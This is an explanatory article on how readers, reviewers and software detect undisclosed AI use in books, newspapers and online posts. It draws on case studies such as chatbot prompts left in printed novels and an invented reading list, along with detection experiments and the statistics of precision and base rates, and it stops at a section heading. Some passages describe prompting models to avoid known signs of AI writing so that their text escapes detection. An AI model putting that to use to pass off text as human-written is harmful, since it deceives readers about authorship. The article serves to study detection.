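# Audiences as detectors of undisclosed AI influence: how readers, fans and reviewers spot hidden AI use, and how often they are right

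## What counts as undisclosed model influence, and how a detector is scored

Since chatbots and image generators came into wide use, people have often suspected hidden AI use in work presented as human. In October 2026, a reader of a Chinese supernatural suspense novel, *终焉路独行* (roughly "Walking the Last Road Alone"), found a sentence in the middle of the printed story that read like a chatbot's closing offer to fine-tune some of the wording so that the style better suited the mood. 红星新闻 (Red Star News), in *实体书出现疑似AI提示词“需要我再微调部分语句吗”等，作者称被改编出版后才出现* (2026), found that the sentence was not in the original version, which the author had serialised online. The author denied ever using AI and suspected that someone had run the manuscript through a model while adapting it for print. A member of the publisher's staff told another outlet that the firm would recall and destroy the copies it had sent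 out, and that the author was not at fault.

The case is a small example of undisclosed model influence, which occurs when an AI model plays a part in what people read, see or hear, or in what persuades them, and nobody tells them. A "model" here is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large collections of text, images or sound and can then produce more. Crowd detection occurs when many members of an audience infer hidden AI use and report it without anyone directing them. How often the crowd is right depends a good deal on what it claims to have found.

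### Authorship, assistance and persuasion

A reader who calls something "AI" could mean that a model produced all or part of it, which is AI authorship. The reader could also mean AI assistance, where a person made the item and a model helped, for example by correcting the grammar or suggesting an outline. AI persuasion differs from both because it concerns the audience, whose thinking a model is steering.

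There is no sharp line between authorship and assistance. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI text, describes one writer who accepts a model's outline but composes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and then rebuilds each paragraph. Schnell says that asking which of the two essays is "AI-written" combines several questions: who supplied the ideas, who settled the structure, who produced the words, who revised them, and how far the result depended on the help. A person can supply the ideas and a model the words, or the reverse. Translation is an awkward case because a model that translates a human's article produces every word the new reader sees.

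The Chinese novel also falls somewhere in this range. The online original runs to about 2.7 million characters, and the author had heard before the adaptation that the publisher would need to cut and change much of the plot. A model may have only smoothed the author's own sentences, which would count as assistance, or it may have written new passages to cover the cuts, which would count as AI authorship within an otherwise human book. We can't tell which happened from one stray question on the page.

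Persuasion is distinct from both. A gardening guide written entirely by a model may change nobody's opinion. A campaigner, however, could ask a model which argument is most likely to move a particular voter and then write the message by hand, and a reader looking for machine prose would find none. Spotting AI authorship can help readers spot persuasion, because someone who learns that a forum regular is a bot has a reason to go back over its arguments. But a reader can know that a machine wrote a text and still adopt its view.

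### Where disclosure rules draw the line

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, bases its disclosure rule on who made the first version. Under Amazon's *Content Guidelines*, a publisher must declare text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if a person edited them heavily. If a person wrote the text and used AI only to brainstorm, refine or check it, the content is "AI-assisted" and need not be declared. So two books with nearly identical wording can have different disclosure requirements, depending on whether a person or an AI tool drafted them. Schnell's own essay would be a hard case, since a model generated portions of the early drafts and Schnell then rewrote most sections. Any of the model's text that remains would probably count as AI-generated under Amazon's wording.

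Other bodies require disclosure of different uses because they have different aims. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission says the EU's rules are meant to reduce impersonation, fraud, deception and "manipulation at scale", and to protect democratic processes. The duty to label text, which has applied since 2 August 2026, therefore covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label, but a self-published AI-generated book on climate change does, unless a competent person has reviewed its substance (a spelling check is not enough) and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. An AI translation of a human-written article needs no label under the EU rules once a person has properly reviewed it, whereas Amazon requires publishers to declare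 AI translations however much anyone edits them.

The Commission wants to limit manipulation, but the duty to label a text depends on its subject, its origin and who checked it. Rules of this kind mostly concern authorship and address persuasion only indirectly. For example, a newspaper could run an AI-written article arguing for one side of a referendum without labelling the text, provided a responsible editor had approved it.

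Valve, which runs the computer-games shop Steam, has changed which uses of AI it asks developers to disclose. Valve's *Content Survey*, its documentation for game developers, says that their answers help customers to see whether a game meets their expectations. It covers any content made with the help of AI during development, including code. PC Gamer reported that in January 2026 Valve narrowed the disclosure form to marketing material and content that players consume, which leaves out tools that a studio uses behind the scenes. A player who suspects that a model wrote some of a game's code may therefore be right even if the studio has hidden nothing that Valve still asks about.

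Schnell distinguishes four claims an accusation can make, each stronger than the last: a text resembles machine output, a machine probably produced it, this person used the machine, and this person broke a rule. Each step requires additional evidence, but people arguing online about a suspicious book can go from the first claim to the last in a single sentence.

### What can settle a case

Scoring a judgement requires knowing independently whether AI played the role in question. This knowledge is called ground truth, and it comes in a few forms that vary widely in quality.

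The simplest evidence of undisclosed AI use is an admission. The OECD's *Publisher Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Photography Book* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, reports that a Chinese publisher apologised, offered refunds and withdrew a photography guide in January 2026. According to the summary, nearly half of the guide's images came from AI, including some that showed people with six fingers or toes. Admissions are usually good evidence because the person making one stands to lose by it. But people can only admit what they know, and a publisher may not know whether a freelancer used AI.

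A production artefact is a concrete trace of how someone made the item, such as a leftover prompt, an invented source or an author who does not exist. A style cue, by contrast, is a feature of wording or appearance that people think is typical of AI but that a human could also produce. The sentence in the Chinese novel is an artefact, since hardly anyone would type it into a story on purpose. It is strong evidence that someone used a model on the text at some point, but much weaker evidence of who did so or how much of the book the model affected. *小说实体书被指“出现AI微调提示词”！出版社称正核查来源* (唐 and 彭, 2026) reports that a staff member at the publisher, when asked, said the house does not edit or proofread with AI and was still trying to find out at which stage the line got in.

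Dated drafts can narrow that down. Like notes, saved versions and earlier publications, they are provenance evidence, meaning evidence of where an item came from. IT之家's *网文实体书曝AI回复内容，出版社：回收销毁已发书籍，重新修订* (2026) recounts that readers of the novel looked up the web version, and that most people concluded the publisher had made the slip. The author added that the platform locks the text of a finished serial, so nobody could have edited it later. The locked text is good evidence about the stray sentence, but it does not show that the author wrote the rest unaided, because it records only what the author uploaded and when. Drafts have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Schnell counts them among the better kinds of evidence but notes that people can manipulate some of them. Many honest writers also keep no drafts.

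A publication date can occasionally show that an accusation of AI use is wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) found that Amazon reviewers had called a 2018 book and a 2019 book AI-made. Those reviewers were wrong, since both books came out before ChatGPT existed.

In an experiment, researchers know which items are AI-generated because they collected some from people and generated the others with a model. Experiments are therefore the only setting where it is easy to count the AI items that a judge missed. They are also somewhat artificial. The researchers decide what counts as "AI", typically choosing clear-cut cases over the mixed histories that Schnell describes, and participants usually know that they should be looking for it.

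Most public cases have none of this. *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026) is an unusually frank account of one. On 30 November 2026 the literary magazine's editors received an anonymous email alleging that a contributor had built much of a writing career on AI output. They reread the contributor's piece, noticed constructions that they associate with AI, and ran it through two automated detectors, programs that classify text as human or machine-made. Both flagged it. The contributor denied the charge, suggested that a grammar checker might be to blame, and had no notes or drafts to show. The editors say they are "very confident" but cannot be "entirely certain", and they did not name the contributor. They have also yet to decide whether they object to grammar checkers or AI translation, so the case has no agreed definition of unacceptable AI use and no known answer.

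Many of these disputes go unresolved because innocent and guilty writers both deny the charge, and the finished text seldom shows who is telling the truth. Schnell shows that the words alone could prove AI use only if no human could have written them, which is never true of ordinary prose. Adding another detector helps less than it seems to, because that detector can also be wrong. A sanction doesn't prove AI use either. Readers still disagree about how the horror novel *Shy Girl* was written, and Wall points out in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that the book's withdrawal looks like proof of guilt but may reflect only doubt.

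Settled cases are also a skewed sample, because users who carelessly leave a prompt on the page are easier to catch than those who delete it. A list of confirmed discoveries will therefore make audiences look better at detecting hidden AI use than they are.

### The rates and the formula

When it is known whether AI was used, four quantities describe how well a judge (a reader, a crowd or a piece of software) detects it.

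The true positive rate (TPR), which Schnell calls sensitivity, is the share of AI-made items that the judge calls AI. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that the judge calls AI. Both are needed to score a detector, since a judge who calls everything AI has a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%.

The base rate is the share of all items in a setting that really involve AI. It describes the setting and has nothing to do with the judge's skill. Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, and it depends on all three of the others:

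precision = (TPR × base rate) / (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are AI-made and draw an accusation. The bottom adds the share that are human-made and draw one, so it covers every accusation, right or wrong. The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for calculating how likely a cause is given the evidence.

If a judge accuses human and AI work at the same rate, precision equals the base rate, so an accusation carries no information. For accusations to be right more often than wrong, TPR divided by FPR has to exceed the number of human items per AI item. This is harder to achieve when AI work is rarer, so a judge who does well in a test with equal numbers of each can still make mostly false accusations where AI work is rare.

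People often confuse precision with the true positive rate because both sound like "how often the judge is right". The true positive rate is the share of known AI items that the judge caught. Precision is the share of the judge's accusations that are true, which is what the accused person and everyone watching want to know. People can also misread a detector's percentage. Both of the Martello Journal's detectors reported a 100 percent probability that the piece was AI-generated, but Schnell explains that such a figure may be a rescaled internal score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made.

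The Martello editors also noted that both detectors advertise false positive rates of a fraction of one percent at most, and thought it wildly unlikely that both would err across everything tested. This argument is reasonable if the advertised rates hold for literary prose and the two programs don't tend to make the same mistakes. With a false positive rate that low, precision stays high unless AI submissions are very rare. The first condition is the weak point, because error rates measured on one kind of writing may not carry over to another.

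A judge can miss AI involvement or falsely accuse someone of it. The miss rate is 1 − TPR. Misses mostly harm the audience, who paid for, trusted or took opinions from something under a false impression, and the human writers and artists who lose a sale or a prize to it. These losses are spread over many people, most of whom never learn of them. A false accusation falls on one person, who is usually named, and Dibia observes that suspicion attaches to named authors whether or not it is accurate. A judge who becomes readier to accuse will generally miss less AI use but accuse more innocent people, so choosing how suspicious to be is partly choosing who should bear the harm.

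Scoring detectors item by item can also hide false accusations against people. A reader who called the printed *终焉路独行* AI-made would score a true positive, since a model had evidently handled the text. If that reader also blamed the author, and the author's account is right, the accusation would be false but the score would not change.

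## The evidence readers point to

The evidence people give for calling something AI ranges from none to a chatbot's reply left in the middle of the page. Dibia's study of Amazon reviews, which appears to be the first of its kind, shows what readers cite between these extremes when nobody has asked them to look for AI.

In late February and early March 2026, Dibia collected reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. Three categories were about AI, two covered other technical subjects (computer security and programming languages), and three were non-technical (gardening, American history and motivational self-help). To measure suspicion of AI authorship, Dibia used 863 one- to three-star reviews from the top of Amazon's "most helpful" order. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer alleged AI authorship, and Dibia checked by hand every review that scored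 5 or more. The count of accusations is therefore fairly reliable, but it doesn't measure how many were true.

Only 38 reviews, or 4.4%, were flags. The rate was 35.1% in the Generative AI category (13 of 37 reviews), 5.7% in gardening (8 of 141) and 5.4% in computer security. No other category went above about 3%. All 13 flags in the Generative AI category fell on three books, so the 35.1% rate reflects those titles more than how readers treat books about generative AI in general.

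### From bare assertion to production artefact

Two of the 38 flagged reviews made no claim about AI. Dibia had a model sort the other 36 by the main evidence each reviewer gave. The table below lists the results roughly from weakest evidence to strongest.

| Main evidence | Reviews | Example or typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | "Feels like it was written by AI" |
| Prose style | 8 | Em dashes, repetitive structure |
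| Shallow or generic content | 7 | Little depth or originality |
| Poor writing | 4 | Bad grammar, careless editing |
| Departure from the author's known style | 1 | "this doesn't read like her at all" |
| Factual errors | 2 | Specific claims that are wrong |
| Untraceable author | 3 | "the author doesn't exist" |
| AI output visible in the book | 4 | Malformed pictures, chatbot formatting |

Only seven reviewers relied mainly on a production artefact, and another seven gave no evidence. A reviewer who gives no evidence may still be good at recognising machine prose, but nobody else can check the claim.

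Style cues at least give other readers something to look for. One reviewer of a book about AI listed em dashes and sentences with three points as ChatGPT's "signature grammar". In Interaksyon's *Too many em dashes?* (2025), the psychologist Roger Kreuz describes a study in which many participants named heavy use of em dashes as a sign of chatbot text. Those participants were only marginally better than chance at detecting such text. Kreuz suspects that the belief persists because experienced writers use em dashes most, and people distrust writing that seems too good. Wall recounts that the Reddit user who alleged AI use in *Shy Girl* complained of adjectives before almost every noun, constant similes and descriptions in threes, all of which are also common in novels written by humans.

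Readers also disagree about whether good or bad writing suggests AI use. Four of Dibia's reviewers treated bad writing as the main evidence of AI, but in an earlier experiment that Dibia cites, frequent chatbot users took flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

Shallow content is also weak evidence, because people were writing thin, formulaic books long before chatbots. All six flags in computer security were for study guides to CompTIA exams, which certify IT workers. These guides follow the published exam objectives, so they tend to look formulaic whoever writes them.

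A departure from an author's usual style is better evidence because readers can compare the writing with the author's own earlier work. The one reviewer who relied on it had read many books by a well-known gardening author and thought the latest sounded like a series of web searches. But a human ghostwriter or a heavy-handed editor could cause the same change.

How strongly a factual error suggests AI use depends on the kind of error. People often get dates wrong, but they less often cite a book that doesn't exist. An invented source is therefore closer to a production artefact, the strongest kind of evidence in the table. Production artefacts also vary in strength. A reviewer of a colouring book noticed a figure with leaves growing out of its head, which is hard to explain as a human illustrator's slip. An author whom nobody can trace is more ambiguous, since many self-published writers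 use pen names.

### The subject of the book

Dibia also counted how many of the reviews that complained strongly about shallow content blamed AI. When the book was about AI, 13.0% did, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. One explanation is that people who have just read about AI are quicker to think of it as the cause.

The difference could also arise because books about AI are more often AI-written. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers, which fits this explanation, but Dibia can't separate the two explanations. The percentages also rest on small numbers, about 16 of 123 reviews for AI books and 6 of 136 for non-technical ones. Outside the three heavily flagged titles, the AI categories contain only seven flagged reviews, so at least nine of the 16 must concern those three books.

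It is also unclear whether AI as a subject is what prompts these allegations. When Dibia compared only books from 2023 or later, 7.2% of critical reviews of technical books on other subjects alleged AI authorship, close to the 9.3% for AI books and well above the 2.9% for non-technical books. But the 7.2% figure covers only eleven books, and four of the seven allegations were about one exam guide.

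The clearest evidence that readers can mistake bad writing for machine writing comes from two accusations against books published before ChatGPT was released. In 2024 a reviewer wrote that most of a 2018 book was "AI generated". In 2025 another complained that the thin, simple explanations in a 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT". Both reviewers could have checked the publication date, but neither seems to have considered it.

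Dibia doesn't calculate a false positive rate, but the study's figures allow a rough estimate. About 223 of the critical reviews concern books published before 2023, and these two accusations make up roughly 1% of them. The equivalent figure for newer books is about 5%. The 1% probably underestimates how often today's readers make the mistake, because some reviews of older books will date from before ChatGPT, when nobody would have suspected AI. The rate is also higher per book, since only about 16 of the 78 titles are that old and two of them drew a false accusation. A human author with enough dissatisfied readers has a fair chance of being wrongly accused of using AI.

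### Ambient and corroborated suspicion

Dibia uses "ambient suspicion" for isolated accusations in which a reader calls writing "AI-generated" to complain that it is generic, without concrete evidence. In "corroborated suspicion", several independent people flag the same item and cite such evidence.

Eight books drew two or more flags, but only four met the second definition, which also requires at least one reviewer to cite production evidence. Two of the four were about gardening and two were about generative AI. The exam guide with four flags didn't qualify because its reviewers cited only poor writing and style or gave no evidence. They may all have reacted the same way to a formulaic book. Amazon reviewers can also read one another's reviews, so two accusations on the same page may not be fully independent.

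Dibia had no ground truth for the newer books and so could not show that corroborated suspicion is more accurate, though it is reasonable to trust it more. The sample also leaves out books that never became bestsellers, where AI-made titles might be more common and reviewers scarcer.

Shoppers can easily miss even repeated accusations. Half of the most helpful critical reviews of the most-flagged book alleged AI authorship, but the book still averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews. Flagged books ranked no lower than the others on Amazon's lists. However, every book in the study was already a bestseller, so this comparison would miss any books that suspicion had kept off the lists.

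### Chatbot replies in published novels

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 come closer to ground truth, because someone found an artefact and someone else then admitted to using AI. In January 2025, members of a Reddit forum for romance readers saw screenshots of a novel by K.C. Crowne in which the words "Thought for 13 seconds" introduced an improved version of a scene. Tangermann's *Readers Annoyed When Fantasy Novel Accidentally Leaves AI Prompt in Published Version* also describes a find that May on a smaller forum for romances in which one heroine has several male partners. A reader of Lena McDonald's *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* had found a note in chapter three stating that the passage now matched the style of J. Bree, a bestselling author in the same genre.

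Screenshots are easy to fake, so another forum member bought the book and reported that the passage was real. When 404 Media bought a copy for *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels*, the note was gone, but reviews on Amazon and Goodreads still included images of it. Someone with access to the file had presumably removed it. An e-book can change after publication, so readers who find an artefact need to save a copy quickly.

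On 21 May the account Indie Book Spotlight posted these examples on the social network Bluesky, along with a third that a reader had found in a printed novel by Rania Faris. Crowne told Tangermann that the wrong draft had gone up with an AI prompt in it, and admitted occasionally using AI to brainstorm or get past writer's block, but said every story was "fundamentally my own". The Daily Dot's *Authors slammed after AI prompts show up in published books* reports that Faris blamed a beta reader, someone who comments on a manuscript before publication. Another writer said Faris had offered to show messages proving this and then withdrew the offer. The Daily Dot could find no contact details for McDonald, who seems to have made no public admission.

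The readers were right that chatbot text had got into these books, and Crowne's statement confirms it in one case. A Goodreads reviewer went further and assumed that all of McDonald's other writing used AI too, because three books in the series had come out between January and March 2025. That pace is suspicious, but a writer could also have finished a series before releasing it.

Other readers evidently passed over the same artefacts. Tangermann quotes the novelist Krista Ball, who was amazed that none of Crowne's early readers had mentioned the chatbot's reply and wondered whether some were only skimming. They may instead have seen it and not minded.

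### The invented summer books

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which were real, according to The Public's Radio's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The list credited famous novelists with plausible but nonexistent books, such as a thriller by Andy Weir about a conscious AI system.

Futurism recounts that a book podcaster known as Tina Books shared a picture of the page on Instagram, and the novelist Rachael King spread it on Bluesky. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* quotes Kelly Jensen, an editor at the website Book Riot, who looked in a library's newspaper database and found that the page was genuine and not something made up as a joke. Anyone with a catalogue could check whether the books existed. Futurism's reporters checked and found that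 the first ten entries were either imaginary or credited to the wrong author. Min Jin Lee, one of the supposed authors, publicly denied having written the novel on the list.

Invented books alone do not prove that a model was involved, because a writer could make up titles without help. In this case, the writer admitted it. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reports that Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer responsible, told the outlet that the list was partly AI-generated and that there was no excuse for not checking it. King Features, the syndicate that had sold the supplement to newspapers, said that Buscaglia had not disclosed the AI use. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that the syndicate then fired him.

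Some readers were less accurate about who was to blame. One Reddit user asked whether the paper's editors used AI consistently in their work, but the newsroom had neither written nor approved the list. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* found that nobody at the paper's owner had reviewed the supplement.

*The Philadelphia Inquirer* had printed the same supplement on 15 May, three days before the *Sun-Times*, but its article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) attributes the uproar to the Chicago version. The evidence was just as visible in Philadelphia, so the discovery seems to have depended on a page reaching someone who knew the authors' work and had an online following.

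### The quotations in *The Future of Truth*

Journalists rather than ordinary readers exposed the third case. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum recalls that a *New York Times* reporter called five days after publication to ask for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher.

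The newspaper then checked the book's quotations with the people they were attributed to. Its report, which the Miami Herald ran as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying a passage that compared language models to a mirror. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations were not in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited, and that they got her views wrong.

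Other errors were harder to spot. Meredith Broussard had said the words the book attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the work cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre found that one quotation mixed his words with a phrase he had never used. He thought the ideas agreed with his work, so a reader who knew his views well would have had little reason to doubt the quotation.

Rosenbaum admitted on 18 May that the book contained "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". By October, he said 26 had failed checking. The manuscript had been through five rounds of editing, which he says caught obvious inventions, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. The *Times* report mentions no reader who had noticed the problem first. Finding it required access to the people quoted or a patient search of their books.

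The AI influence in this case was also partly disclosed. Rosenbaum said in his acknowledgements that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing, but he couldn't warn readers about false quotations he hadn't noticed. He says that many people online then claimed AI had written the whole book, which he denies. The fabricated quotations are good evidence that nobody had checked those passages properly, but poor evidence about who wrote the rest of the book.

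### Wikipedia's shared list

Some communities pool their knowledge of such clues. Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a public page called "Signs of AI writing", based on chatbot text they have found in the encyclopedia. Many entries are style cues, such as inflated claims about a subject's importance, promotional language and overused em dashes. Others are artefacts, such as remarks meant for the chatbot's user, unfilled blanks, and web links tagged as coming from ChatGPT.

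The editors warn that a person may have written text with these features, because models learned to write from human text, including Wikipedia's own articles. They also treat the signs as symptoms of possible deeper problems, such as claims that no source supports. Fixing only the wording may leave those problems in place and make them harder to find. The editors list perfect grammar among the unreliable indicators, although the experienced chatbot users in Dibia's comparison had relied on it.

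### Why style cues decay

A style cue is useful only while it is more common in AI text than in human text, and that difference can shrink as models or human writers change. Interaksyon's article gives an example from early 2025, when ChatGPT began calling ordinary questions "amazing" or "fantastic" and OpenAI rolled back some of its changes after users complained. Readers who had learned to recognise a chatbot by such praise would soon have needed another cue. Dibia suggests that reviewers may associate AI with bad grammar partly because some of the books they read came from older or cheaper models.

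Writers can also remove the cues. Replacing every em dash in a manuscript takes seconds, and a user can tell a chatbot to avoid the habits on a published list. Wikipedia's page therefore helps people hide AI use as well as find it. Careful users will be the first to drop a well-known cue, which leaves it most common among people who don't know about it or have nothing to hide.

People seem to be picking up the phrasing of chatbots. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (expanded in 2025), Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. They found that the use of words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. Speech is useful evidence because people can't paste a chatbot's answer into a conversation, although some speakers may have been reading from scripts that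 a chatbot helped write.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek avoided much of that difficulty in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) by studying unscripted speech, largely from podcasts on science and technology. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while similar words that chatbots don't favour showed no consistent trend. The researchers couldn't establish whether speakers had picked up the words from chatbots or the words were becoming fashionable anyway. Either way, the words are now a less reliable sign of AI use because more people use them.

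A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of AI texts and 3% of human ones, and one text in ten is AI-made. If readers accuse every text containing the phrase, about 53% of their accusations will be correct. If models and their users then halve their use of the phrase while human writers double theirs, the figure falls to about 22%, even though the phrase is still more common in AI texts.

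## How accurate individual readers and automated detectors are

In tests where researchers know which items are AI-made, most people do little better than guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could, and in the other seven they took no clear position. Dibia summarises older experiments with similar results. People scored 50–52% on AI-written self-descriptions, and training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, only to about 55%.

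People did best with voices, where all three results were clearly better than chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. However, Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, not judgements, so a study with few judges could hardly show a result better than chance. Two people who screened personal statements for a physical therapy course identified the AI ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet even this didn't count as better than chance. The review is good evidence about ordinary readers, but its method could easily miss a few exceptional ones.

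In one of the two successful text results, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written a story 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women held typed conversations. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been warned. That study is tiny, but the gap matters because most audiences aren't looking out for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another study in which people mistook text from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

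*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers could recognise posts altered by AI. The researchers had two models rework each of six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 in four ways. Each of the 214 participants judged one original post and three altered ones. They recognised 67.3% of the human posts but 43.0% of the altered ones, and when unsure they tended to assume that a human had written the post. Telling a model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to spot. Participants recognised 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the prompt was simply to refine the text.

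Overall, participants gave the right answer 49.1% of the time, which the researchers call near chance. But three-quarters of the posts were AI-altered, so anyone who called every post AI would have scored 75%. The true and false positive rates are therefore more informative than overall accuracy. Readers wrongly called 22% of the human posts AI, about half the rate for altered posts, so they could tell the two apart slightly. That wouldn't be enough to justify an accusation, because if one in ten posts on a real feed were AI-altered, only about 18% of such accusations would be correct.

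### Five people who could tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a group of readers who were far better. The researchers collected 150 non-fiction articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications, including *National Geographic* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The 300 articles formed five sets of 60, each with a different kind of AI text:

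- GPT-4o, with no attempt to avoid detection
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic
- GPT-4o, with every sentence then paraphrased
- o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering
- o1-pro "humanised", meaning that its prompt included a guide to the signs of AI writing and told it to avoid them

Freelancers read the articles with the titles removed and didn't know the articles came in pairs. For each article they chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes during the experiment.

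Four of the first five freelancers didn't use chatbots for writing. On the plain GPT-4o set, these four had a true positive rate of 56.7% and a false positive rate of about 52%, so they labeled human journalists' articles as AI-generated almost as often as they did GPT-4o's, but their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5. One of the four used chatbots every day for other purposes, so familiarity with chatbots may not be enough to recognize their writing.

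The fifth, who edited AI-generated text daily, was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with similar backgrounds. Individually, these five experts averaged a true positive rate of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 3.3% on the same set. Their average confidence was 4.39, only slightly higher than that of the non-experts, so readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

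When the researchers took the majority verdict of the five experts, it was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro article that it called human. It accused no human writer. The individual results were much less consistent:

| AI text | Majority vote: true positive rate | Individual experts: true positive rates | Individual experts: false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86.7–96.7% | 0–6.7% |
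| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 86.7–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 16.7–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23.3% |

One expert caught at least 26 of the 30 AI articles in each of the first three sets, then five of the 30 by o1-pro, and then none of the humanised ones. Another wrongly flagged none of the human articles in the GPT-4o set but nine of the 30 in the Claude set. A third had a false positive rate of 23.3% in the humanised set. These errors didn't show in the vote because the experts seldom misjudged the same article. Someone who relied on just one expert could have got a very bad answer without being able to tell.

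### What the experts noticed

Non-experts treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the chatbots of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The human articles contained more small errors than the AI ones, but non-experts expected the opposite. They also tended to take a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which is a bad rule for judging journalism.

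The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and originality in 24%. They noticed when every quoted person in an article sounded the same, or when it ended with vague optimism. They also noticed that models use alternatives such as "notes" and "explains" where journalists repeat "says". Only one expert noticed the names of the people quoted, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah.

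Some of these clues misled the experts. The expert who missed nearly all the o1-pro articles took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used both freely. When experts mistook a human's article for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the journalist had used a word like "delve". That mistake should become more common as people pick up words that chatbots often use.

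### Limits of the expert result

The paper's title credits people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing, but frequent use didn't guarantee skill at detecting AI text. To find the four additional experts, Russell and colleagues tested ten people who often used language models, had edited AI text and had worked as writers or editors. Five failed a short trial on articles that had fooled most of the original freelancers, and a sixth fell short on the full set of 60. The trial was hard, so these six may still have been better than average. But readers can't assume that their experience with chatbots would let them match the five who passed.

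The researchers also used the GPT-4o set to choose the experts, so high scores on it partly reflect that selection. The other four sets are better evidence because they contained new articles.

The vote made no errors on the 150 human articles, but a real false positive rate of up to roughly 2% remains plausible. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 150 articles would be about 5% (0.98^150). Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases (3/150). If only one article in 100 were AI-made, a 2% false positive rate would make about two in three accusations false.

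The main experiment also provides little evidence about novels. In a pilot with stories from a Reddit writing forum, the four non-experts caught 62.5% of the AI stories, a slightly higher share than with articles. But many of the differences they spotted were superficial. Reddit users typed in capitals and shortened "you" to "u", and nobody had told the model to do the same. Edited fiction would have fewer such clues.

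No study seems to have repeated the experiment with expert readers and the models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from professionals who were not chosen for their skill at spotting AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate up to 100 application essays each, about half of them probably AI-generated. GPTZero labelled as AI 67.8% of the essays that the officers thought more likely AI than human. The officers' AUC, the chance of finding a random AI essay more suspicious than a random human one, was 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did better than most people in Ramos's review but much worse than Russell's experts, although some of GPTZero's labels could be wrong.

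### How automated detectors work

Few readers can consult five experts, and many now paste suspicious text into an automated detector. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. But as Schnell points out, people also write predictable prose, especially in a second language or in a technical field with standard phrases.

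Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's training pairs human texts with very similar AI texts, which stops the network from relying on differences in subject. The developers also search for texts that the current version gets wrong and train the next version on them, a method called "negative mining".

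The network gives each text a score, and a threshold determines whether the text is labeled as AI-written. Companies that sell detectors mostly set the threshold to keep false accusations rare, so their detectors miss more AI text.

### How often they are wrong

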